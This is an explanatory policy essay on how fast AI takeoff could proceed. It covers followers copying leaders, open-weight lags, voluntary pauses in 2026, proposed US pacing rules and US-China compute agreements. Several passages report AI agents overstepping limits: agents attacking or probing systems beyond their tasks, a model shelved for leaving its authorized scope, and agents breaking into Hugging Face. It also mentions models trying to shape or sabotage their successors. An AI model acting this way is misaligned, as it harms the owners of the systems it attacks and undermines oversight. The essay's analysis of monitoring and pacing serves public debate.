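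The report makes 23 recommendations, meant to be worthwhile even if the risks turn out to be small. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would draw up the thresholds and receive at least $84 million a year. Other recommendations would fund technology for checking how data centers use their chips. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of the report, Fist, Khan and colleagues warn that without such technology, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing.

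Some of the institute's recommendations could make takeoff faster. It wants the United States to make data centers and power supplies easier to build, partly to extend the country's lead over China. A longer lead would give American companies more room to slow down, but more chips would also let them go faster if they chose to.

OpenAI's experience in August suggests the thresholds would also have to cover research with weaker models. Otherwise a company could comply by moving its chips from one research project to another. To detect this, outsiders would need to know how the company divides its compute. The institute asks companies to publish that breakdown but opposes a legal requirement. Pistillo and colleagues report that even in the most extensive independent assessment so far, a planned check of how much compute went to safety was dropped partway through.

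## Fast followers, copying and open-weight releases

A company can decide how much of its research to hand to AI, but it has less control over who learns from the results. A fast follower is a developer that soon matches the leader's capability, largely by copying or learning from the leader. Followers limit how long a leader can slow down before being overtaken, and they may also reduce what the leader gains by hurrying.

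### How followers catch up

Published research is one way AI knowledge leaks to competitors. Google published the transformer, the design behind most current language models, in 2017, and OpenAI then used it to overtake Google in generative AI. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, a 2026 Lawfare article by the law professors Arbel and Tokson, gives this as one of several examples.

A product can help rivals even if its developer keeps the method secret. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI disclosed little about how it built o1, but rivals now knew that the approach worked and could concentrate on it. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives a similar example from biology, in which a small academic team nearly reproduced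 the protein-structure model AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release.

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Epoch AI guesses, on patchy evidence, that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs several-fold, and by more if the follower only wants narrow skills. But distilled models may do better on benchmarks than in general use, and followers still have to train them by trial and error to reason well in many settings. A leader can also keep its best model to itself, which prevents rivals from distilling it. That could matter a great deal during takeoff, when the most useful models may be those a company runs internally for its own research.

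Researchers take knowledge with them when they change jobs, and they move both from leading companies to followers and the other way. Leading companies can also outbid followers. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. Theft could give a rival the whole model at once. Arbel and Tokson consider AI data centers easier targets than classified government facilities, and note that intruders have already stolen proprietary data from at least one major AI company.

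The last route is open weights, a model's trained parameters published for anyone to run and modify. DeepSeek built some of the smaller versions of R1 on Llama, an open-weight model from Meta. An open-weight release gives others a finished model, though not necessarily the data and methods used to make it.

Copying has to make up for a large difference in resources. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and Epoch AI doubts that copying can fully offset a gap of that size. Leaders also copy followers, especially when followers publish their models. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day it was released might need three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept improving its own models. Copying mainly helps a follower stay close behind, and it would need more compute or better ideas of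 its own to take the lead.

### Measured lags

Several organizations estimated in 2026 how far open-weight models trail closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private. They include Epoch AI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose estimate is in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page has newer figures.

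| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General capability, from many benchmarks | 4 months |
| CAISI, April 2026 | General capability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking skills | 6 to 7 months |

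The four-month figure is probably too low. For each day of the period, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. This method counts a statistical tie as catching up, and the lag rises to six months if the open model has to score strictly higher. The average gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Open-weight models also tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers cannot prepare for. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

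AISI's figure combines two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) released in June 2026, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. The lag had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. But AISI warns that these results do not predict whether open models will match the large jumps in hacking ability seen in Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. In a later joint test by AISI and CAISI, Moonshot's Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

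The gap between Chinese and American models is a separate measure from the gap between open and closed models, since some Chinese models are closed and some American ones are open. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

These lags run from one public release to another, so they exclude any time a leader spends using a model privately first. They also give little information about the leader's closest rival, which is often another American company with closed models. Arbel and Tokson describe the leading companies as trading places on the leaderboards every month.

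### Why a stopped leader stays ahead for longer than its lead

A leader that is six months ahead can usually stop for more than six months before a follower draws level, because the follower loses its source of things to copy. Gan represents this with an equation for the follower's capability, *F*_B:

d*F*_B/d*t* = own research + *δ* × (*F* − *F*_B)

Here *F* is the leader's capability and *δ* is the fraction of the gap that copying closes each month. A follower that pulls ahead has nothing left to copy, so the second term falls to zero.

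Suppose the leader is 6 units ahead and both developers advance by 1 unit a month, with the follower getting 0.2 units from its own research and 0.8 from copying. If the leader stops, the follower still advances by 1 unit a month at first. Copying then adds less as the gap narrows, falling to 0.4 units a month at the halfway point and almost nothing near the end. The follower takes 3.8 months to close the first half of the gap and 8.2 months to close the second, a total of 12 months to make up a six-month lead.

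If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the general result is

catch-up time ÷ lead = (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *u*

where *u* is the ratio of copying to own research when the leader stops. In the example *u* is 4 and the result is about 2. As *u* approaches zero the result approaches 1, because a follower that relies entirely on its own research keeps going at the same speed. So for any given lead, the leader can stop for longer if its follower depends more on copying.

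Gan's full example lets research accelerate and sets *δ* at 10.6% a month. It assumes, based on judgments by the AI Futures Project, that a follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. For both to hold in the model, the follower must initially get 81% of its progress from copying. With the simpler formula and the same 12 months, that share would be 94% for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month lead. Nobody has measured the share directly.

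Given the compute figures above, 12 months may be too long. In Gan's example, the follower's own research is only 13% as fast as the leader's would be at the same capability and date. Under Gan's square-root assumption, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would do research about 32% as fast. Gan calculates that a follower starting six months behind would catch up in 9.1 months at a relative speed of 27% and in 7.6 months at 42%, so a developer with a tenth of the compute would need eight or nine months.

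A leader can also slow down without stopping. It keeps its lead as long as it progresses at least as fast as the follower could through its own research. In Gan's example, this takes a research share of only about 0.86%. If the leader's share is 0.5% and a quarter of its compute goes to safety research, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. Better security would give the leader more time. Halving the rate of copying lengthens the catch-up time by 2.9 months, while cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens it by 1.5 months. Gan does not model how difficult or costly either would be.

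### What open weights do to takeoff

Open-weight releases let more people do AI research, which tends to make takeoff faster. Anyone with enough chips can use a published model as an automated researcher, and the leading companies can use whatever these outsiders discover. The size of the effect depends on how many chips outsiders have and how good the published model is. Outsiders with old models and few chips probably add little to frontier progress while the leaders are racing, but they would matter much more if the leaders stopped.

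Open weights also reduce the reward for being first, which tends to slow takeoff. Customers won't pay much extra for the best model if a free one is nearly as good. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that five Chinese open-weight models held the top places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Epoch AI cautions that OpenRouter's figures can mislead, because most Claude users probably reach it some other way. In Gan's racing model, takeoff takes much longer when arriving early matters less.

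But a smaller reward can still depend heavily on timing. Suppose a developer can charge a premium for a new model only until an open copy appears six months later. Each model earns less than it would without the copy, but the developer needs a new one every six months to keep charging the premium. Open weights slow the race only if they reduce what a developer gains by releasing a model a month earlier, and total profits can fall without reducing that gain.

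A smaller lead gives a cautious leader less time to slow down, which tends to make the most dangerous part of takeoff faster. The effect depends on whether the leader would have used that time and on who releases their model's weights. A leader that releases the weights of its best model gives up much of its lead at once. A follower's release doesn't change the leader's lead over that follower, but it brings many other developers up to the follower's level, so the leader has to worry about them too.

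Open weights can also spread capability more smoothly, because people outside the leading companies can use fairly advanced systems and see each step sooner, even if the frontier doesn't slow down. Whether this helps depends on how large the steps are and whether people can adapt before the next one. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the software platform Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. But Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. AISI regards the lag of open models as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed models. Those defenders have less time to prepare if everyone gets experience with a capability sooner.

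The importance of these effects will probably change as AI improves. Today's open models mostly affect prices and security. A published Automated Coder could do much of the research itself, so the number of people able to run it would matter far more for the speed of takeoff.

### If every company published at once

In theory, enough openness could end the race among AI companies. Gan considers an ideal case in which every company immediately publishes all its capability findings, so they all work from one shared frontier. A company that does more research then advances its rivals as much as itself and gains no advantage in competing for customers. Its research also makes everyone's systems more dangerous, including its own, so it no longer leaves most of that danger for others to bear. Both reasons for racing disappear, and the companies slow to the pace they would choose jointly, as they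 would under a common rule.

Gan gives three reasons why real releases fall short of every company publishing everything at once. A company that publishes after a delay keeps a head start for as long as the delay lasts. Companies can keep some research private, which restores their reason to hurry. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. Current open-weight releases are even further from the ideal, because they mostly come from followers, months after the leaders have built something similar in private. The result supports a rule requiring all companies to publish everything at once, but it is much weaker evidence about the effect of one company's release.

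Foreign rivals are a serious problem for such a rule. In Gan's other model, which includes a foreign follower, a leading country would lose its lead after about 13.6 months if all its companies adopted the jointly preferred pace.

A developer also cannot undo the release of a model's weights. AISI points out that it can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and that others can remove the model's safeguards. Suppose the leading companies agree to stop at the Automated Coder, but one of them has already published the weights of its Automated Coder. By the arrival formula used earlier, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could download the model and complete takeoff on its own in about 33 months, and one with a hundredth would need about 51 months. The agreement would therefore delay the end of takeoff but could not prevent it.

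Some restraints might still be enforceable despite open weights, because both of these developers would need a large and growing stock of chips, which a government might be able to find and limit. Open-weight releases can much more easily undermine rules that apply only to the makers of closed models. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models for cyber risk do not yet cover open models.

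### Whether there is a race to win

If knowledge leaks this easily, being first may bring little advantage. Arbel and Tokson argue that the "AI race" between the United States and China has no finish line and offers only small, temporary rewards for leading. Rivals soon copy whatever the leader discovers, so when the leader moves faster, they often do too. Customers can easily switch between models, so the first company in a market has trouble keeping it. Some technologies, such as stealth aircraft and the machines that print advanced chips, have given their makers decades-long leads, but those leads rest on factories and practical know-how that are much harder to copy than an algorithm.

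Gan's equation supports part of this argument. In the earlier example, the leader advances by 1 unit a month and is six months ahead. If it permanently doubles its speed, copying speeds up too, and its lead eventually settles at 6.75 months. Its advantage in capability, however, more than doubles, from 6 units to 13.5. Because knowledge leaks, the lead never reaches 7.5 months however fast the leader goes, but during a fast takeoff a few months can separate very different systems.

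In Gan's 18-month takeoff, a follower six months behind the leader starts with a gap equal to 6% of the distance between the Automated Coder and top-expert-dominating AI. If it stays six months behind, it has covered only 29% of that distance when the leader reaches top-expert-dominating AI, so the gap has grown to 71%.

Arbel and Tokson accept that AI able to improve itself could give its owner a durable lead, but only if the growth is exponential. They doubt that it will be, because technologies usually show diminishing returns and chips and electricity would become bottlenecks. These are reasonable doubts, but Davidson and Houlden already allow for diminishing returns and still estimate that an initial acceleration is more likely than not. Arbel and Tokson also expect rivals to catch up soon after the rivals' own systems begin to improve themselves. In the 18-month example, the follower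 would eventually catch up, but the leader would first have far more capable AI for months.

Whether those months would be decisive depends on what the leader could do with them. Arbel and Tokson argue that a country could win permanently only by conquering or disabling its rival, and that even very advanced AI might not neutralize nuclear weapons that are not connected to any network. Their case against racing is strong when the goal is commercial leadership or an ordinary military advantage, but weaker when a government expects a fast takeoff and fears what a rival might do with a few months' lead. Their main reply to such a government is that deploying superintelligence before anyone can reliably control it would be reckless, whichever country got there first.

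### DeepSeek as a test case

DeepSeek, a follower with relatively little compute, published a competitive model, and the response gives some evidence of how rivals react. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, compared with a speculative estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's o1.

The clearest change after DeepSeek released R1 was that several other Chinese developers released open weights. Baidu had been committed to closed models but opened ERNIE 4.5 and cited DeepSeek as a reason, which is stronger evidence of DeepSeek's influence than timing alone. Meta reportedly set up "war rooms" of engineers to work out DeepSeek's techniques. If so, R1 changed what those engineers worked on, but this doesn't show that Meta's next models arrived any sooner.

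R1's effect on spending is harder to isolate. The largest American technology companies planned far more capital spending for 2026 than for 2025, so R1 evidently did not end the buildout, though its low training cost might have persuaded them that they needed fewer chips. R1 may have encouraged the buildout, but growing customer demand and competition among the American companies would also have increased spending. Plans or board papers from just before and just after January 2025 would be much better evidence than annual totals of R1's effect on both spending and release dates.

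American talk of a race predates R1. President Trump rescinded his predecessor's order on AI safety reporting as one of his first acts in office, in the same month that DeepSeek released R1, which was too soon for the decision to be a considered response to the model. Official attention to Chinese models increased afterwards. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to evaluate them, and NIST, CAISI's parent agency, describes its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek as a response to that plan. By July 2026, American AI companies wanted the government to regulate Chinese distillation of their models, according to Brookings' *Why Washington fears China’s open-source AI* (2026).

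DeepSeek's 2026 model, V4 Pro, put pressure on rivals mainly through its price. AISI estimates that one long attempt at its simulated network attacks costs $1.19 with V4 Pro and about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, although V4 Pro did not get as far. Axios reports that businesses were already moving to cheaper Chinese models before Kimi K3 appeared in July, and DeepSeek's model was among the five most used on OpenRouter.

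R1 may have had no such effect on customers. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that Anthropic's revenue depends on. If they are right, rivals had not yet lost many customers to R1 and reacted to it because of what they expected followers to do next.

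## Slowing down alone: voluntary pauses and national rules

"Slowing down" can mean three things. A developer can delay releasing a finished model to customers, pause some of its training while its other research continues, or slow its capability research as a whole, for example by giving that research less compute. Only the third directly lengthens takeoff. A company that delays a release by three months can use the model for its own research during that time, so the frontier moves as fast as before while outsiders see less of it.

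Release delays and training pauses can still slow research indirectly. Followers cannot distill an unreleased model, and a company without a new product has less revenue to spend on chips. But these effects depend on what the company does in the meantime.

### The pauses and pledges of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in 2026 after their agents attacked or probed systems outside their assigned tasks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that the company paused part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards, for two weeks in August. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that the company paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

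OpenAI went further in late September. The Press Trust of India reported that the company was pausing all other training, evaluation and tool-using work with its most capable models. Reuters reported a few days later that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

| Event in 2026 | What it slowed |
|---|---|
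| Executive order on AI, June | Releases, if companies wait for the government to examine their models |
| *Pacing the Frontier* letter, July | Nothing directly; employees asked for government help in building tools for pacing |
| OpenAI's pauses, August | Some training |
| Anthropic's pause, August | Some training |
| Amodei's essay, September | Nothing directly; he called for slower capability research |
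| OpenAI's pause, late September | Training and some research with its most capable models |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, shelved in September | A release |
| White House Accord, September 29 | Nothing directly; companies agreed to controls and audits |

The August pauses were too short and too narrow to slow AI much. Gan's arrival formula implies that even a developer that stopped all capability research for two weeks at the start of takeoff would finish only about five days later, because its compute would keep growing during the pause. The same pause halfway up the capability scale would delay the finish by about twelve days, because the extra compute would have less time to make up the loss.

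OpenAI's September pause came closest to slowing research, because agents without tools cannot run experiments. The company said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Its use of agents soon grew again, and by November its research agents were running almost twice as long per human workday as in mid-August, according to Pistillo and colleagues. Weaker models may have done some of that work, but the pause did not leave the company with fewer hours of AI research than before.

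According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), the order encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had set the period at 90 days. Both versions concern releases, so a developer could comply with either without slowing its research.

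In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), went further and called on companies to improve capabilities more slowly, though without halting training. He thought that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time to advance alignment. He proposed that companies first give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies then agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments finally seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to taking only the first of these steps on its own.

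Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk also endorsed the essay, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. If Musk is right, "pacing" would widen the gap between private and public AI without changing the length of takeoff.

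### What one company achieves alone

Gan calculates what would happen if one of three equal companies cut its research share to 0.06%, the level under the common rule, while its two rivals did whatever was best for them. The rivals would lower their shares only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%, compared with 6% if the rule bound all three companies. Acting alone, the company would achieve 27% of the common rule's reduction in risk.

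The rivals slow down a little because they now have more to lose. With one competitor nearly out of the contest, each rival wins about half the time instead of a third, so it would lose more in a catastrophe. Each also gains less from finishing earlier, because there is one fewer company to take customers from. In Gan's payoff formula, finishing a month earlier improves a rival's prospects in the contest by about 2.3% instead of 2.5%.

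Smaller cuts have even less effect on the rivals. The takeoff lengths below come from putting the rivals' research shares into the arrival formula.

| Restrained company's research share | Rivals' research share | Rivals' takeoff | Risk if one company restrains itself | Risk if all three do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 20.1 months | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 18.7 months | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 18.5 months | 68% | 52% |

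Even a near-total stop by one company lengthens takeoff at the frontier by only two months. Most of the fall in risk comes from the restrained company no longer creating danger itself. If the rivals had stayed at 50%, the probability of catastrophe would still have fallen to about 61%.

The rivals' response also depends on how much commercial leadership is worth. If it were worth less than three times a company's other value, rivals would speed up slightly when one company restrained itself a little. In Gan's example, it is worth exactly three times as much. Restraint could achieve more than Gan's calculation shows, because his companies do not copy each other and their safety spending is fixed. A leader whose rivals had been copying its discoveries would slow them more by stopping, as the previous section explained. It could also spend the freed compute on safety research and publish the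 results.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, hopes for a "race to the top", in which a company adopts a responsible practice and competitors copy it to attract staff and customers. Altman's promise about evaluators is an example, but evaluators barely slow a company down. A practice that made a company lose its lead would be much harder to spread this way. Amodei acknowledges that the strategy works best for a company in front, and that being in front accelerates the field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that others then follow Anthropic toward superintelligence as well as toward better practices.

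### What the White House Accord leaves free

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has more signatories than any of these pledges, but it doesn't address speed. Each company agreed to internal controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The Accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. Gan argues that it will not slow the race, because each company can still choose its research share and gains as much as before from arriving early. Writing the same four commitments into law would make them binding, but it would leave that freedom and incentive in place.

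The audits might even make takeoff slightly shorter, as a higher required safety share would. If they made safety research 25% more productive and companies didn't speed up, the probability of catastrophe in Gan's model would fall from 75% to 63%. But racing companies would raise their research share from 50% to 61%, so takeoff would last about 17 months instead of 18, and the probability of catastrophe would fall only to 66%.

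The strongest argument for the Accord is that auditors could later enforce a limit on speed. Companies cannot trust each other to slow down unless they can see inside each other's research, and Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying any pacing commitment. Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by November. In his second essay, Amodei proposed legislation that would go further than the Accord by limiting the pace of the frontier and setting "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". He still considered an outright pause neither feasible nor desirable.

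### Four instruments for a national rule

A national government can bind all of its own companies, which removes the domestic part of the race. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) sets out four ways for the United States to do this.

The simplest option is a temporary pause. Companies would have to use all their compute to run inference for outside customers, so none would be left for training. The pause would be easy to check, and companies would keep earning revenue. But they could still prepare data for later training runs, and their human staff could still make inference more efficient, so the AI Futures Project regards the pause as a stopgap.

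Compute floors would let some research continue. In the main example, a company must use at least 70% of its compute for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for capabilities. Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so the rule would require companies to publish the code and results of their safety work. A company that used its safety compute for capability research would then fund the work alone but share the benefit with its competitors. However, if publication would reveal how its best models work, the company might run its safety experiments on less relevant ones. The proposal would start with a safety floor of perhaps 5% and raise it once auditors had worked out what companies could keep secret.

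Companies would also find ways to use the services they sell to customers for research. A developer could sell inference to another firm, have that firm generate training data with it, and buy the data. The proposal would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on records of how customers use their models.

A model lag would restrict the models used for AI research rather than the compute. Companies could use a model for this research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would often get a model before the company's own researchers could use it, reversing the usual order. The lag would also delay the point at which a model is capable enough to sabotage its successor's training.

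The lag slows research most when progress is fast. Under Gan's assumptions about research productivity, if AI covers a tenth of the capability scale in nine months, nine-month-old models do research at 79% of the speed of current ones. If it covers half the scale in that time, the figure is 32%. If AI does not rapidly improve itself, the rule should therefore slow research very little.

The two rules therefore add time at different stages. The AI Futures Project used its own simulation, but Gan's equations give a similar pattern if each rule starts at the Automated Coder milestone. The table uses the Project's assumption that spillover from safety research is equivalent to using another 5% of compute for capabilities.

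| Rule | Length of takeoff | Second half of the capability scale |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | 2.9 months |
| Compute floors, no spillover | 33.1 months | 4.0 months |
| Compute floors, with spillover | 28.2 months | 3.7 months |
| Nine-month model lag | 25.6 months | 6.0 months |

The floors add ten months or more, nearly all of it while AI is weaker, whereas the lag adds less than eight months in total but doubles the time with the most capable systems. One reader of the post worried that under a lag, new capabilities would build up without real-world evidence about alignment. It is also hard to decide when a model has "finished training", since developers keep improving models afterwards.

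The fourth instrument is a risk ceiling. The government would set a maximum for the chance that a company's operations cause an existential catastrophe, for example 1% a month, and outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate that chance. To stay below the maximum, a company would need a convincing safety case, a documented argument that its work is safe enough to continue. In the AI Futures Project's worked example, the ceiling cuts the risk from 75% at full speed to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Both figures are the forecasters' judgments, and Gan takes his 75% from this example.

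A ceiling would reward safety directly. A company that caught a model trying to shape its successor's goals would have a reason to withdraw it, whereas compute floors would let the company carry on if it stayed within its budget. A ceiling would also let a company go faster when it had good evidence of safety. But nobody has shown that assessors can estimate such risks to within a percentage point, and METR's existing risk report gives no numerical estimate. Companies would press the assessors for lower numbers, and a hostile government could use a subjective judgment to punish a company. A compute floor is cruder but harder to abuse, because it applies to every company equally.

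### Promising safety without knowing what safety research can do

Extra months reduce risk only if researchers learn something useful in them, and nobody knows how fast they would learn. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* examines how this uncertainty affects two promises a regulator might make. One is a risk ceiling, which limits the danger in any month, and the other is a development deadline, which limits how much later AI may reach any level of capability than it would at full speed, so that a foreign rival does not overtake. Gan allows 12 months of delay, based on the AI Futures Project's estimate of how long China would need to catch up with the United States if it halted development.

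A ceiling limits the danger and lets the delay vary. In Gan's example, staying under the ceiling requires a delay of 12 months if safety research is as productive as he assumes, 25 months if it is half as productive and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. Compute floors, pauses and model lags instead fix the dates in advance and let the danger vary. A government that adopts a ceiling may lose its lead without planning to, and one that adopts a compute floor may find that the extra time added little safety.

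The conflict between the two promises follows from a short calculation. Without any safety knowledge, operating the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times Gan's ceiling of 0.0492 for all three companies together. Safety knowledge *S* multiplies the hazard by e^(−*S*), so the final model needs

*S* ≥ ln(2.82/0.0492) ≈ 4.05.

If a company put all its compute into safety research, *S* would grow by at most 0.236 × *a* per month, where *a* is the productivity of safety research relative to Gan's assumed value. Learning enough would therefore take at least 17.2/*a* months. Takeoff can last at most 30 months, because it takes 18 months at full speed and the deadline allows 12 more. If *a* is below 17.2/30, or about 0.57, no rule can keep both promises.

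This is only a minimum, since a company that spends everything on safety never develops the final model. Gan shows that a company can keep both promises with a policy he calls "learn-then-replay" if *a* is at least 0.69. The company spends the first year entirely on safety research. It then repeats its original development path with an eighth of its enlarged compute, as in the gradual restart described earlier, and spends the rest on safety. At a productivity of 0.69, the probability of catastrophe is 8% instead of 75%. Customers get nothing until takeoff ends at month 30, so they lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. If the regulator can rule out any productivity below Gan's assumed value, a version with 7.5 months of initial safety research reduces the loss to 4.1%.

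If safety research achieves nothing, the longer exposure can make slowing down harmful. In that case, when Gan sets each rule to use the full year of delay, compute floors raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points and a model lag raises it by 16.8. The lag does worse because it adds time late in takeoff, when the models are most dangerous. The lag's main advantage, more time with highly capable AI, therefore depends heavily on using that time well.

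AI Futures Project forecasters think a month of pause is worth more late in takeoff, because smarter AI can help with safety research. In Gan's main example, a one-month pause with the usual level of safety research reduces danger most at the start of takeoff and increases it after about month 16. The two positions differ over how much researchers can learn from weaker models. If safety research becomes three times as productive during takeoff, and half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies by the end, the best time for a year-long pause in Gan's example moves from the start to about month 9. A pause then lowers the probability of catastrophe to 27%, compared with 30% for a pause at the start.

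### Whether the government has the power

The AI Futures Project claims that the US government could require pacing today with little preparation. One reader replying to the project's post objects that no statute mentions compute allocation or limits on capability. The president might try to use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, but the Supreme Court has ruled that it does not authorize peacetime tariffs, which suggests that judges would also resist its use for pacing. A pacing rule would use the Defense Production Act to restrict data centers, although the act is meant to increase production. The reader estimates that passing a new law, setting up an agency and writing the rules would take four to six years. The forecasters' own median dates for the Automated Coder range from 2027 to 2030.

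Another reader replies that Congress passed emergency laws within days after the attacks of September 11, 2001 and during the COVID-19 pandemic. Those cases show that Congress can vote quickly, but an agency would still have to define outside inference, hire auditors and defend the rules in court. A temporary pause would need the fewest definitions, so it might be the only one of the four instruments that a government could impose in an emergency. The ceiling, which the AI Futures Project considers the best instrument if done well, would need the longest preparation.

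Auditors' access is a more immediate weakness. METR has employee-level access at Anthropic only because Anthropic allows it, and a company could withdraw permission if an audit threatened to delay its training. Bank examiners, by contrast, have a legal right to enter. A law giving AI auditors the same right would not itself slow AI development, but it would make all four instruments easier to enforce.

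### Giving up the lead

The most common objection to a national rule is that foreign companies would not slow down. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants to keep China from overtaking during any slowdown, with the help of chip export controls and measures against distillation and theft.

The AI Futures Project replies that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have weaker models to distill and less advanced algorithms to steal. It adds that American companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined state. If China can steal each new system soon after it is built, American companies gain little by racing, and a slower pace combined with better security might even produce a larger American lead.

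How much the United States can slow down without losing its lead depends on how fast China can do research on its own. In Gan's example, described in the previous section, the leader stays ahead with under 1% of its compute in capability research, but the follower is very slow on its own. If the follower did research at the speed that a tenth of the leader's compute implies under Gan's square-root assumption, the leader would need a share of about 5%. The proposed compute floors leave exactly that share, so they would probably preserve the lead against such a follower, though with no margin, while the United States would lose the lead if it paused indefinitely.

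The objection is therefore strong against a long national halt and weaker against a partial slowdown. It is also stronger the earlier the slowdown starts, because a country that uses up its lead before the Automated Coder delays the start of takeoff but is less able to lengthen takeoff afterwards. The AI Futures Project's members disagree about whether aggressive pacing is worthwhile yet, though they all favor it from roughly the Automated Coder onward.

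They also suggest that the United States could speed up again if China were about to overtake it. That would protect the US lead but end the slowdown. With the chips they had accumulated, the companies would then move faster than before, leaving researchers more time with early systems but less with the most capable ones.

The AI Futures Project gives another reason to start in the United States, which is that China might then choose to slow down too. The first reactions to Amodei's essay gave little sign that it would. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. Until China chooses to slow down, an American rule can slow Chinese companies only by giving them less to copy.

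## Agreements between countries and limits on compute

An agreement between the American and Chinese governments could slow both countries' companies at once. To change the speed of takeoff, it would have to limit at least one input to AI research. Some inputs are much easier for a rival to inspect than others.

A cap on research compute acts most directly, because developers slow down as soon as they have fewer chips for experiments and AI researchers. But inspectors would have to distinguish compute used for research from compute used to serve customers. Limits on algorithmic research, the search for software that gets more out of the same chips, act almost as directly, but new ideas leave no physical trace. Inspectors could more easily verify a ceiling on the size of training runs, since large runs need large clusters. However, companies could still experiment below the ceiling, and a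 compute overhang would build up. A limit on the number of chips takes longest to work because existing chips keep running, but it restricts every use of compute, and inspectors can count chips.

### Plan A

*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's July 2026 scenario, recommends a policy called Plan A. Under Plan A, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, halt frontier development in 2035, once AI matches the best human experts, and let it resume in 2040. Without the deal, the AI Futures Project has superintelligence arriving in 2030. Plan A therefore lengthens takeoff as well as delaying superintelligence, and about half of the added time comes after AI matches the best human experts.

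Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* how the two governments would check on each other. Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, so auditors could follow each new chip to a licensed buyer. Most existing chips are in data centers too large to hide, and inspectors could use sales records to trace many of the rest. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. Both countries would then move their chips into data centers that the other side can audit, using monitoring technology that should take one or two years to get ready.

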